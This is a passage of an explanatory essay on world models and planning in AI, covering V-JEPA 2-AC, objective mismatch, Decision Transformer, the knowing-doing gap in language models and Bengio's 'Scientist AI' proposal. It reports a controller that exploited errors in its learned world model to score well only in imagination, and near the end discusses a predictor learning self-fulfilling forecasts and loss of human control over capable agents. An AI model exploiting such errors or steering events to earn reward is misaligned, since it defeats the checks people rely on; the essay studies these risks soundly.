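In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) turned part of this proposal into a system that moves a robot arm. They first trained a network on more than a million hours of internet video, hiding parts of each video and having the network predict a description of the hidden parts. This network could not plan, because its predictions did not depend on actions. They then trained a second network, V-JEPA 2-AC, on less than 62 hours of robot-arm video and a record of the arm's movements. The recordings included both successes and failures, without labels to distinguish them.

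V-JEPA 2-AC can therefore predict what the camera will show after a given movement, but it has no reason to prefer one movement to another. The experimenters supply that reason with a photograph of the result they want. The system scores a sequence of actions like this:

E(a₁, …, a_T) = ‖P(a₁, …, a_T; s, z) − z_g‖₁

Here z is the system's description of the current camera image, s is the current position of the arm's gripper, and z_g is the description of the goal photograph. P(…) is the predicted description after the actions a₁ to a_T. The bars mean the system subtracts one description from the other, number by number, and adds up the sizes of the differences. A lower total means the predicted scene is more like the photograph.

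The arm can move in endlessly many ways, so the system cannot score them all. It uses a procedure called the cross-entropy method:

1. Draw a batch of action sequences at random, from a bell curve for each part of each action.
2. Predict where each sequence ends.
3. Score each ending by its distance from the goal.
4. Keep the best few sequences, and work out their average and their spread.
5. Draw a new batch around that average with that spread, and repeat steps 2 to 4 several times.
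6. Carry out the first action of the final average, take a new camera image, and start again.

Suppose the gripper can only move left or right, the goal is 10 centimetres to the right, and a sequence is one movement long. The first batch contains movements of −6, −1, 3, 7 and 12 centimetres. If the predictions are accurate, these movements end 16, 11, 7, 3 and 2 centimetres from the goal. The best two are 7 and 12, which average 9.5. The next batch, drawn around 9.5, might be 6, 8, 9.5, 11 and 13. The best two are now 9.5 and 11, which average 10.25 and are much closer together. After a few more rounds, nearly every draw is close to 10. If the goal had been on the left, planning with the same predictor would have moved the gripper left.

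The real system drew 800 samples in each of ten rounds and took 16 seconds per action on one graphics processor. Assran and colleagues ran the same procedure with Cosmos, a model that generates video, which took four minutes per action with only 80 samples a round. The real system therefore made about 500 predictions a second, compared with about three for Cosmos.

The researchers tested V-JEPA 2-AC on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in its training data. They compared it with Octo, a model that learned to imitate recorded actions and outputs actions directly. Each figure below combines ten trials from each laboratory.

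| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% |

Each figure comes from only twenty trials, so the smaller differences mean little, but the planner was far ahead on most of the tasks with objects. Its predictions did not have to be exact, because it planned again after every movement. When Assran and colleagues plotted the score for one reaching task, the lowest point lay in the right direction but at only about half the correct distance. The arm could cover the rest on its next move. In the reaching tests, the gripper always finished within 4 centimetres of its goal.

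The experimenters made more of the choices than the table shows. In the timed comparison, V-JEPA 2-AC looked only one action ahead, so it could choose only a movement that immediately made the scene look more like the photograph. Tolman's sowbug had the same limitation, since it could approach only what it sensed. To move a cup, the gripper must first go to the cup, which may be away from where the cup has to end up. For these tasks the experimenters therefore laid out the route in three photographs: the gripper holding the cup, the cup near its destination, and the cup in place. The system worked toward the first for four steps, the second for ten and the third for four.

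### What happens when the goal changes

| Design | What predicts | What supplies the values | What chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The driving agent of 2018 | Vision and memory networks | The game's score, during training | A fixed controller |
| MuZero | A model of internal states | Learned rewards and values | Tree search |
| DreamerV3 | A model of compressed scenes | A learned reward and a critic | A trained actor |
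| V-JEPA 2-AC | A model of compressed scenes | Distance to a goal photograph | Repeated sampling |

These agents would respond very differently to a test like outcome devaluation, in which experimenters spoil a rat's food after training. If the experimenters give V-JEPA 2-AC a new goal photograph, its next action serves the new goal. The driving agent would keep racing even if nobody wanted it to, because its controller was shaped by the old score but doesn't contain the score itself. DreamerV3's actor would also carry on as before, like a rat with a habit, until its designers changed the reward and let it practise again in imagination. It could then learn the new behavior without making any real mistakes. MuZero's search relies on values it learned under the old reward, even though searching makes it look like a planner.

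The flexible design also has a weakness, since a photograph is a crude way to specify a goal. It cannot show that a cup may stand anywhere on the shelf, or that breaking the cup is worse than dropping the spoon. Assran and colleagues suggest that later systems should accept goals in words.

Resemblance to a picture of the goal can also be a poor measure of progress toward it. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) calls the performance of planning by distance between compressed descriptions promising but still limited. It trains the descriptions so that the distance between two of them reflects how hard it is to get from one to the other, which makes the distance a form of learned value. *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* (2026) describes a system that still uses the basic loop of sampling, scoring and replanning, repeating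 it until the agent reaches the goal or runs out of allowed moves.

### Accurate predictions and bad choices

Engineers usually train a world model to predict as accurately as possible, then use it to perform a task. Because training rewards only accuracy, not performance on the task, a more accurate model need not lead to better actions. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert et al., 2020) named this problem. A later survey, *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert et al., 2023), reported that a model's accuracy often does not correlate with the quality of the actions.

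A model with smaller prediction errors can lead a planner to a worse choice. For example, say two movements would leave a gripper 4 and 6 centimetres from its goal, so the first is better. One model predicts 9 and 11 centimetres, which is off by 5 each time, but the first movement still looks better. Another predicts 5.5 and 4.5, which is off by only 1.5 each time, but now the second looks better. A planner needs the differences between its options, while the usual measures of accuracy mostly reflect how well the model predicts what the options have in common.

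Min, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, measured these two kinds of error separately. They put a simulated world back into exactly the same state and ran 300 different sequences of actions from it, recording both the real and the predicted endings. If zⱼ is the real ending of sequence j and pⱼ the predicted one, the average error over K sequences splits into two parts:

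(1/K) Σ ‖pⱼ − zⱼ‖² = ‖p̄ − z̄‖² + (1/K) Σ ‖(pⱼ − p̄) − (zⱼ − z̄)‖²

The bars over p and z mark averages over all sequences. The first term on the right is the error the sequences share, and the second is the error in how they differ from one another.

Min and colleagues tested four kinds of model on four tasks, such as pushing a T-shaped block and going from one room to another. The shared error was the larger part of the total error in 14 of the 16 model-task combinations. They then replaced one part of each prediction with the truth and left the other unchanged. In six of the 14 combinations, correcting only the differences gave a better ranking of the actions than correcting only the shared error, even though it left more total error.

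A shared error in the predicted positions can still reverse a choice, although a shared error in the final scores cannot. Suppose the goal is at 10 on a line and two actions end at 6 and 8, so the second is better. A model that places both endings 6 too far along predicts 12 and 14, which makes the first look better. When Min and colleagues had a different model, LeWorldModel, carry out actions selected in this way, correcting the shared error worked better on two tasks. They also tried training models to get the differences right, but could not confirm that the resulting agents succeeded more often.

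LeWorldModel's training includes a term that keeps its descriptions of different scenes apart. Without that term, prediction error fell by a factor of about ten thousand, but success rates fell on every task. If a model describes every scene in nearly the same way, it can predict the next description almost perfectly, but every action seems to lead to the same place.

On one task, moving a cube, the fault lay in the values. Min and colleagues in effect gave the planner perfect foresight by replacing the predicted endings with the real ones. Even then, the models' measure of the distance between each ending and the goal had almost no correlation with the cube's physical distance from its target. *Two Actions from One State* (2026) similarly reports that a new training method made a model better on every task at ranking actions by its own measure of distance, but slightly worse on the cube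 task at ranking them by physical distance.

Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, compared the prediction accuracy of three trained versions of LeWorldModel with their success at reaching goals in a world of two rooms joined by a door. The least accurate version made about seven times as much error as the most accurate in predicting one step ahead. The more accurate versions did better on nearby goals, but the least accurate was by far the best planner for distant ones, where the other two finished farther from the goal than an agent moving at random. This was one simple task, with a single training run for each version, so it shows only that a more accurate model can be a worse planner.

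*Search or Scoring?* (2026) reports a broader test, covering 336 pairings of a task and a model. In each pairing, the model was used to rank 30 candidate action sequences and choose one. The median correlation between the predicted and actual rankings was only 0.53, where 1 is perfect agreement. The model's choice solved the task in 171 of the 336 pairings, while the plain average of the 30 candidates solved it in 254. Even in the third of pairings where the model's rankings were most reliable, the average solved more tasks, 80 to 66. In these tests an agent did better by ignoring the model's rankings than by following them, though the candidates must already have been fairly good for their average to work.

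Another experiment nearly reproduces Guthrie's rat. *Not All Errors Matter* (2026) describes an agent that must go through a door and then head for whichever of its possible goals is active. The experimenters added noise only to the agent's information about which goal that was. In 240 attempts, the agent succeeded 197 times, walked into a hazard 35 times, and ran out of time 8 times. In one of the failures described in detail, it never settled on a goal and moved in circles until the attempt ended. The total prediction error did not reveal these failures.

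### Exploiting the model's mistakes

A planner looks for the action with the best predicted result, but a predicted result may be very good because the prediction is wrong. The more actions the planner compares, the more likely it is to encounter such an error.

Ha and Schmidhuber ran into this problem in their second experiment, which used a game where the player has to survive fireballs thrown by monsters. They trained a controller entirely inside the world model's version of the game. In early attempts, the evolutionary search produced a controller whose movements kept the simulated monsters from firing, or made fireballs vanish as they formed, but the same movements had no such effect in the real game.

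To make this harder, they added randomness to the model's predictions, with the amount controlled by a setting called temperature. The scores are the average number of time steps the player survived, out of a possible 2,100.

| Temperature | Score in the imagined game | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
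| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the lowest temperature, the controller played almost perfectly in the imagined game but did slightly worse in the real one than a player moving at random, who survived for 210 steps. The controller with the best real score had done less than half as well in its imagined game as the lowest-temperature controller had in its own. Randomness helped because a trick that depends on a particular mistake in the prediction stops working when the prediction varies. Too much randomness made the imagined game too hard to learn from.

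Unlike a rat buried in thought, this controller acted decisively, but on something false. Planning again after each action, as the robot arm does, limits the effect of such errors because a new camera image replaces the mistaken prediction. A controller trained only in imagination has no such check until it reaches the real world. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) recommends testing models inside a working loop because small errors can build up once an agent acts repeatedly on its own predictions.

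### Worlds that wait for a player

Some of the most impressive world models do not choose anything. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in August 2025, turns a written description into a scene that a person can explore with a keyboard, generating each new image in response to the person's latest input. It predicts what a walk along the beach would look like, but it doesn't decide whether to go there. When DeepMind placed SIMA, an agent that follows instructions, inside these worlds, it gave the goal only to SIMA, which sent its movements to Genie 3.

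Systems like this can still help an agent that has its own way of choosing. In *World-in-World*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) connected various image and video generators to simulated agents. One component proposed several plans, the generator produced a video of what would happen under each, and another component scored the videos and picked a plan. The agent carried out all or the first part of that plan, then the cycle repeated.

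In one task, the agent had to find the spot from which someone had taken a photograph. Using a large vision-language model, which handles both images and text, it succeeded in 35.4 percent of attempts without a generator and 46.5 percent with the best one. In another task, where it had to identify an object that was partly hidden or seen from an awkward angle, its success rate rose from 50.3 to 64.8 percent. On tasks with a robot arm, the best generator raised the vision-language model's success rate only from 44.5 to 46.5 percent, probably because contact between objects is much harder to predict than a change of view. When a different, weaker component proposed the arm's movements, the same generator raised the success rate from 24.0 to 44.7 percent.

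The same study provides a rough test of how much the choice of plans matters. Zhang and colleagues used one generator, a version of Wan2.1, to predict the outcomes of plans from two sources. On the photograph task, the agent succeeded in 22.9 percent of attempts with plans from simple hand-written rules and 45.1 percent with plans from the vision-language model. But on the task of identifying objects, both agents succeeded about 63 percent of the time, so a better source of plans does not always help.

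Attractive video was a poor guide to success. It mattered more whether the video showed the results of the action the agent had proposed. Further training on actions and their results raised Wan2.1's success on the photograph task from 38.2 to 45.1 percent. Zhang and colleagues call this match between action and video controllability, but they measure it by how closely the predicted images match the real ones, so it is a form of accuracy. Their finding is therefore evidence against judging a predictor by how good its video looks, not against accurate prediction. *WorldArena* (2026) similarly found that the commercial generators Veo 3.1 and Wan 2.6 produced the best-looking video but showed limited improvement on measures that matter to a robot.

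More simulation also helped. When one generator produced an average of eleven imagined futures per attempt instead of three, success at identifying objects rose from 53.4 to 61.0 percent. At these numbers, the benefit of comparing more plans evidently outweighed the added risk of an agent being misled by a wrong prediction.

An agent also has to know when it has finished. *WorldGuide* (2026) points out that ordinary video generation follows its instructions for a preset length of time, without checking whether the task is going well or is already done. WorldGuide therefore puts the generator inside a loop that plans and replans as the task proceeds. Miller, Galanter and Pribram's carpenter had such a loop, since he looked at the nail after every blow. A generator on its own could produce a convincing video of hammering that continues long after the nail is flush.

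## Can a system trained only to predict also act?

A language model can act by predicting text if a program runs the commands it writes. Developers first train such a model to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in an enormous collection of text. If the text so far is a request to delete a file, a likely continuation is the command that deletes it. When the program runs that command, the file disappears, although no planner has compared deleting it with keeping it. A video generator needs much more help, because it can show a hammer striking a nail but something else has to swing a real hammer.

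### When the prediction is the deed

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) set up a simple arrangement of this kind in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*. They had Gemma 2, a family of language models from Google, play a game in which pressing buttons gives varying rewards. The prompt describes a room with five colored buttons, states the goal of maximizing the total reward, and lists each press so far with its reward. It ends with the question "What do you predict next?" The model writes some reasoning and a last line such as ACTION=blue. A small program finds that line, presses the blue button, adds the result to the list and sends everything back to the model for the next turn.

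The model only continues a text, but the program then presses the button named in the continuation. The model's words can therefore lead to action, much as the idea of a movement can start the movement in James's ideomotor theory. The model cannot end up motionless like Guthrie's rat in this game, because the program presses a random button if it finds no valid one in the text.

The prompt helps determine which button the agent presses, because it supplies the goal. A prompt that asked for the lowest total should lead the same network to different buttons. The network only gives a probability for each possible next token, so the program also needs a sampling rule to choose one. Changing this rule can change the agent's behavior even if the network's predictions stay the same. Suppose the network gives "red" a probability of 0.6, "blue" 0.3 and "green" 0.1. If the rule always takes the most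 likely token, the agent presses red every time. If the rule draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities, the agent presses red 60 percent of the time. At a temperature of 2, which flattens the probabilities, it presses red only 47 percent of the time and green 19 percent.

Sometimes an agent should act at random, for instance to keep an opponent guessing. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) reports that language models are bad at sampling randomly even from fairly simple distributions. A model might therefore write, correctly, that it should bluff one time in five, and then bluff far more or far less often.

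Most language models that people use as agents have also had a later stage of training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's answers, and a second network learns to score answers as those people would. Further training then makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original predictor. The network still produces a probability for each token, but these probabilities now describe a policy shaped by the judges' preferences, much as DreamerV3's actor is shaped by its reward. They no longer estimate what a human writer would put next. Strictly speaking, then, a language model is trained only to predict until this later stage begins.

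### Asking for a high score

A predictor can also pursue a reward without that later stage. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, trained a network on recordings of other programs playing Atari games or moving simulated bodies. They wrote each recording as a sequence:

R₁, s₁, a₁, R₂, s₂, a₂, …

Here s is the situation at each step and a is the action that the recorded program took. R is the return-to-go, the total reward from that step to the end of the recording, which anyone can add up once the recording is complete. The network learns to predict each action from everything before it, including the return. To make it act, a program does the following:

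1. Enter a high return as the target, together with the present situation.
2. Have the network predict the action that goes with them.
3. Carry out the action, and subtract any reward it earned from the target.
4. Return to step 2 with the new situation and the remaining target.

Chen and colleagues illustrate this with the task of finding the shortest route through a network of points. The recordings are random walks, and each step scores −1 until the walk reaches the goal. Suppose that from a certain point some walks took three more steps to get there and others took ten. Given a return of −3 at that point, the model predicts the step that the short walks took. Chen and colleagues obtained shortest routes from these random walks by setting the highest possible return as the target at every point. Tolman's unfed rats also learned from aimless wandering, but without the score for each step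 that a Decision Transformer needs.

The target does the job that a reward function does for a planner. To measure its contribution, Chen and colleagues trained the same network on the Atari recordings without the returns. The network still acted, but it imitated the good and bad play in the recordings alike. On a scale where a professional player scores 100, it scored 139 at Breakout and 85 at Pong. With returns, it scored 268 and 106, though the Breakout result varied widely between runs. In the two other games, the difference was small.

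*A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses Bayes' rule to show what such a network computes. If x is the situation so far, the probability of taking action a when the target is R is:

β(a | x) × f(R | x, a) / f(R | x)

The term β(a | x) is how often the recorded players took action a in that situation. The fraction is how much more likely the return R was after that action than in general. The system therefore follows the players' habits, reweighted by their results. If no player ever took an action in that situation, β is zero, so the action's probability stays zero whatever the target return. A real network may generalize from similar situations, but the formula does not account for this. Guthrie's contiguity principle had the same problem with movements an animal had never made.

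The target can be a demonstration of the task or a description of a future state instead of a score. *DT-JEPA* (2026) lists later systems that use such targets and concludes that the choice of target is central to how well these predictors cope with new tasks. In every version, a person or another program has to supply the target before the network can predict anything useful.

### When the good result was luck

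Asking for a good result can go badly wrong when the result depends heavily on chance. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) shows this with a gambling game that has three actions, each making up a third of the recordings. One action always pays 1. Another pays 1 half the time, but loses so much the other half that it averages −2.5. The third is a gamble for different amounts.

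Suppose the target is a return of 1. The formula gives the safe action a probability of 1/3 × 1 / (1/2), or 2/3. It gives the gamble, which returns 1 half the time, a probability of 1/3 × (1/2) / (1/2), or 1/3. A network that follows these probabilities gets an average return of −0.17, although the safe action would return 1 every time. More recordings would not help, because the network already predicts correctly that a third of the players who ended up with 1 had gambled.

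The network predicts what people did when things went well. To choose an action, one needs to know how things will go if one takes it. Bellman's equation weights every outcome of an action, good or bad, by its probability, but a network that uses only the recordings with the desired return leaves out the gamblers' losses.

Paster and colleagues prove that asking for a result works reliably only if assuming the result does not change the odds of anything outside the agent's control. Assuming that a gambler won, for example, makes winning rolls of the dice more likely. The condition always holds in a game without chance, because the same moves bring the same result. The Atari games and simulated bodies in the usual tests involve little chance, so the problem doesn't show up there.

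Paster and colleagues' remedy, ESPER, groups the recordings so that knowing a recording's group doesn't help predict how chance events turned out in it. It then labels each recording with the average return of its group instead of its own return. In the gambling game, a group might contain all the recordings with the same action. They compared ESPER with ordinary return conditioning and with CQL, a strong method that learns values. The best possible score on each task is 1.

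| Task | Asking for a return | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four, opponent plays partly at random | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048, a sliding-number puzzle | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

ESPER still chooses an action by predicting it from a target. But it averages over lucky and unlucky outcomes before training the network, whereas a planner does this averaging while it searches.

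### Predicting the film and the movement together

Robot engineers have recently built predictors that produce a video and the movements that go with it. In some of the designs that *From World Models to World Action Models* (2026) describes, a separate network takes the present image and a predicted later one and outputs the movement that leads from the first to the second. Other designs predict images and movements jointly. *Zero-WAM* (2026) describes several such systems, including LingBot-VA and DreamZero. *Action Images* (2026) represents the robot's movements as pictures, so that a video generator can produce them like any other part of the scene.

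These world action models learn mostly from demonstrations. Given a camera image and an instruction, the network predicts what the arm would do, and what the camera would see, if the arm were carrying out the instruction. It doesn't compare this with other possible actions. V-JEPA 2-AC needed a score because its recordings mixed successes with failures. For world action models, the instruction specifies the goal, and the demonstrations show how to reach it.

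Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?*, asked whether such a robot has to predict the future while it acts, or only during training. They compared two versions of the same model on simulated tasks. Both have a video part and an action part, and they differ only in whether the action part has access to what the video part computes about future images.

| Test | Action part reads the future | Action part does not |
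|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 97.75% | 96.85% |
| Changed lighting, camera, layout and so on | 67.72% | 53.75% |
| Only ten demonstrations of each task | 96.95% | 88.50% |
| New tasks | 6.25% | 2.10% |
| New tasks, after training on video of them | 69.90% | 5.90% |

The last row comes close to what Guthrie described. The new videos contained no record of the arm's movements and were used to train only the video part of each version. Both versions could therefore learn how the new tasks unfold, and both received the instruction. But the training helped the robot do the tasks only if the action part could read the video part's predictions.

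The prediction can be unclear and still guide action. A video generator of this kind starts with random noise and turns it into images over a series of passes, in this case ten. Zhou and colleagues stopped the video part after one pass, when it had processed only noise in place of the future images, and the robot did almost as well. The other nine passes added at most 1.8 percentage points on any of four tests. The action part evidently gets what it needs from the computation that would have produced the video, and does not need the finished video.

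### Knowing the answer and pressing another button

A language model can write out the right answer and then do something else, which researchers call the knowing-doing gap. Schmied and colleagues measured this gap in their button game. They had the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 write down a well-known rule for such games, use it to calculate which button to press, and then press one. The rule, UCB (upper confidence bound), takes each button's average reward so far and adds a bonus that shrinks the more often the player presses that button. A player who follows the rule tries every button before settling on a favorite.

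Over 64 games of 50 presses, Schmied and colleagues found that 87 percent of the calculations picked out the right button. When the calculation was correct, the model pressed that button only 21 percent of the time. In 58 percent of cases, it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried. (The paper's introduction gives this figure as 64 percent.)

These figures understate what the model could do. It usually went wrong by avoiding untried buttons. When the experimenters had every button pressed once at the start, the model did almost as well as UCB, so it could act on rewards it had seen. It failed to act on its own calculation that an untried button was worth pressing.

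The smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, tended to press whichever button appeared most often in the list, regardless of the reward it had given. Schmied and colleagues report that 96 percent of its presses were of this kind, compared with 14 percent for the largest model. The small model behaves much as one would expect from Guthrie's contiguity principle. Schmied and colleagues suggest that the habit comes from learning to predict text, which is often repetitive.

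They then trained the smaller models by reward. The models' rewards came closer to those of ideal play, and the smallest model tried 12 percent more of the buttons. Giving that model an extra point for each untried button raised the share it tried from about 50 to 70 percent. At tic-tac-toe, training raised its average result against a random opponent from 0.15 to 0.75, where 1 is a win. Schmied and colleagues conclude that reward training narrows the knowing-doing gap. But they measured the gap in the largest model and trained the two smaller ones, so the better scores are only indirect evidence that it narrowed. A model trained to imitate recordings of UCB play did about as well as UCB, even when the recordings left out all the reasoning. So writing down the rule isn't necessary for good play, and the gap in the largest model shows that it isn't enough either.

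This gap differs from Guthrie's because the model always takes some action. Its reasoning and its last line, which gives the action, are both continuations of the same text. Training on prediction makes the last line follow from the reasoning only to the extent that it usually did in the training text. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) examined models' internal layers to find where this connection fails. An accurate estimate of a game's hidden facts could still be read from the layers where the model forms its action, and the paper concludes that the model has the information but does not use it. The gap also appears when the model has stated its estimate in words.

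Gemma 2 is an old model, and tests from 2026 suggest that the gap depends heavily on training. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) gave models tasks that all require an outside tool. It measured how often a model judged correctly but acted wrongly, then subtracted how often it judged wrongly but acted correctly. The difference was 42.58 percentage points for an ordinary version of Qwen3-235B and 1.96 points for a version that reasons at length before answering. *PaperGuide* (2026) repeated the button test with three buttons and two models of 7 billion parameters each. When their reasoning was correct, an agent for reading scientific papers pressed the correct button 50.3 percent of the time, and an ordinary model did so 41.6 percent of the time. But their reasoning was correct on only 16.5 and 13.7 percent of presses, respectively, so incorrect reasoning was a bigger problem than failure to act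 on correct reasoning.

It is also hard to show that a model knew the answer. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) tested models on decisions about cancer patients. In 3.1 to 9.1 percent of cases, depending on the model, the reasoning included the correct next step but the final decision was different. A doctor may well mention a treatment to reject it, so mentioning the correct step is weak evidence of knowing that it was correct. The gap was smallest for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, but only because that model committed to a step more readily, often the wrong one.

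*STOCKTAKE* (2026) raises a related objection to studies that compare an agent with an ideal player who can see everything. This comparison includes losses caused by facts the agent had no way of knowing. Measuring what the agent lost by not acting on its knowledge requires comparing it with a player who sees only what the agent sees.

One practical remedy is to have ordinary software carry out the steps that the model writes. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a model can often write a correct algorithm as a program but then fail to follow the steps itself. If an ordinary interpreter runs the program instead, the steps are executed correctly. The model still has to decide to write the program and pass it to the interpreter, but it no longer has to carry out each step by prediction.

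### The same model with a better memory

Results from a much stronger model show how far success can depend on the surrounding program. ARC-AGI-3, run by the ARC Prize Foundation, is a set of simple games without instructions. A player has to find out how each game works and what counts as winning, and the score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports September 2026 results for OpenAI's leading model. The foundation connected the model to the games through two different programs, or harnesses, and varied how much reasoning the model did.

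| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses the conversation when it gets too long. Even without extra reasoning, Astra did better with the Provider Adapter harness than its best result with the Standard harness.

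OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect in July for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest part of a long record, so the model had to work out the game again at each move. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the record raised its score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher figure, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra support the same conclusion.

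These results do not isolate the step from knowing to acting, because the harnesses differ in what the model can remember. A model that forgets how a game works has lost knowledge as well as the means to use it. Similarly, a rat that forgot the maze at every junction would run badly even if its ability to choose were intact. The comparison does show that a score depends on both the model and its harness, so a low score may reveal little about what the model could do with a different harness.

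In a further test, ARC Prize let Astra write and run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to search for routes, others for fighting and for moving patrols, and another to check its predictions against what happened. Astra produces text one token at a time, but when it could choose its own tools, it built a separate model and a separate planner.

### From action back to a map

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, anything that acts well must contain a predictor. The agent in the proof is a policy that chooses an action based on a goal and the history so far. A goal can be a sequence of up to n sub-goals, such as reaching the kitchen and then the garden, or a choice between two such sequences. The agent can be imperfect, but for some failure rate δ, its chance of achieving any of these goals must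 be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

In the proof, an observer gives an agent a choice of two goals and watches its first move. Suppose a push opens a certain door 70 percent of the time, but the observer doesn't know this. He tells a robot either to press a green button and then have the door open at most k times in ten pushes, or to press a red button and then have it open more than k times. If k is 6, the chance of at most six openings is 35 percent, so a good robot presses red. If k is 7, the chance of at most seven is 62 percent, so it presses green. From the switch at 7, the observer can tell that the door opens about seven times in ten, though the robot has never stated a probability.

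By repeating this for every action in every situation, he can reconstruct the whole transition model. If P is a true probability and P̂ is his estimate of it, the error has this limit:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For the door, with a perfect agent and goals of up to 11 sub-goals, the estimate is within 0.20 of the truth. With 101 sub-goals, the estimate is within 0.06 for a perfect agent and within 0.09 for one that does only half as well as the best possible. An agent that can handle long sequences of sub-goals must therefore have an accurate model encoded in its policy, even if the agent often fails.

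The theorem assumes a world that the agent can see completely, with a finite number of situations, laws that never change, and a way to get from any situation to any other. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that considers only the immediate result of its next action need not contain any model. In an experiment with 20 situations and five actions, they recovered a fairly accurate model from agents that failed completely at some goals, so the method can work when its assumptions do not quite hold.

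*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random and cannot see everything. Cifuentes points out that, oddly, an agent in his version can achieve the goals in the proof by pressing the correct button and then moving at random, since it has unlimited time. The agent has to know the odds to choose the button, but it doesn't need to find its way anywhere. He suspects that the result might fail if the agent also had to be quick.

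The theorem supports Tolman over the stimulus-response school in one respect. If an animal could meet enough long-range goals of this kind, even a complete list of its habits would contain a map, whether or not the theorist mentioned one. But the theorem starts from an agent that already takes goals and acts on them, so it cannot explain how a map leads to action. Richens and colleagues say it proves only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. They add that an agent might have learned a model and still act badly because it plans badly.

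They also compare three kinds of inference. A planner works out a policy from a model and a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning works out the goal from a policy and a model. Their procedure works out the model from a policy and a goal. Any two are enough to find the third, but the model alone gives neither a goal nor a policy.

### Keeping the gap open

Guthrie objected that the theory left the rat buried in thought, but some researchers want to build a machine that thinks without acting on goals of its own. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors propose a "Scientist AI" that would only explain and predict. They fear that people could lose control of highly capable agents, and they hope that a system which only answers questions would bring many of the same benefits. They also propose using it to help researchers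 build more capable AI safely.

Keeping such a system from acting takes some care, because its predictions can change the events they describe. If a trusted system forecasts a run on a bank, customers may rush to withdraw their money and prove it right. A system rewarded for correct forecasts might learn to favor forecasts that make themselves true. On Friston's theory, a person raises an arm in this way, by predicting that it will rise. Bengio and his co-authors suggest a training objective that does not depend on interaction with the real world, so that the system gains no reward by influencing events. They also suggest restricting the system to counterfactual questions, such as what would happen if nobody read its answer.

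Critics can object that any such predictor becomes an agent once somebody acts on its output. A short program could use it to predict the results of each of twenty plans, score the predictions and carry out the best plan. A simpler program could use it to predict what a very successful investor would do next, and then do that. The Decision Transformer works in much the same way, so this is a plausible use of a predictor.

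The objection refutes the claim that a world with Scientist AIs would contain no dangerous agents, but it is weaker against the claim that the predictor itself has no goals. If somebody had wired Kelvin's tide predictor to a lock gate, the two together would have controlled the water, but the predictor would not have acquired a purpose. Keeping the predictor separate from the goal and the choice rule is also useful in practice, because the people who add the goal and the rule can inspect them, change them or leave them out. In a language model trained by reward, by contrast, the preferences are spread through the same billions of numbers as the knowledge.

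How much this protects anyone depends on how people use the system's answers. A researcher who asks it for a design, understands the design and then decides whether to build it still makes the choice herself. If she builds whatever it describes because she can no longer follow the reasoning, she is doing the same job as the program that searched for ACTION=blue.
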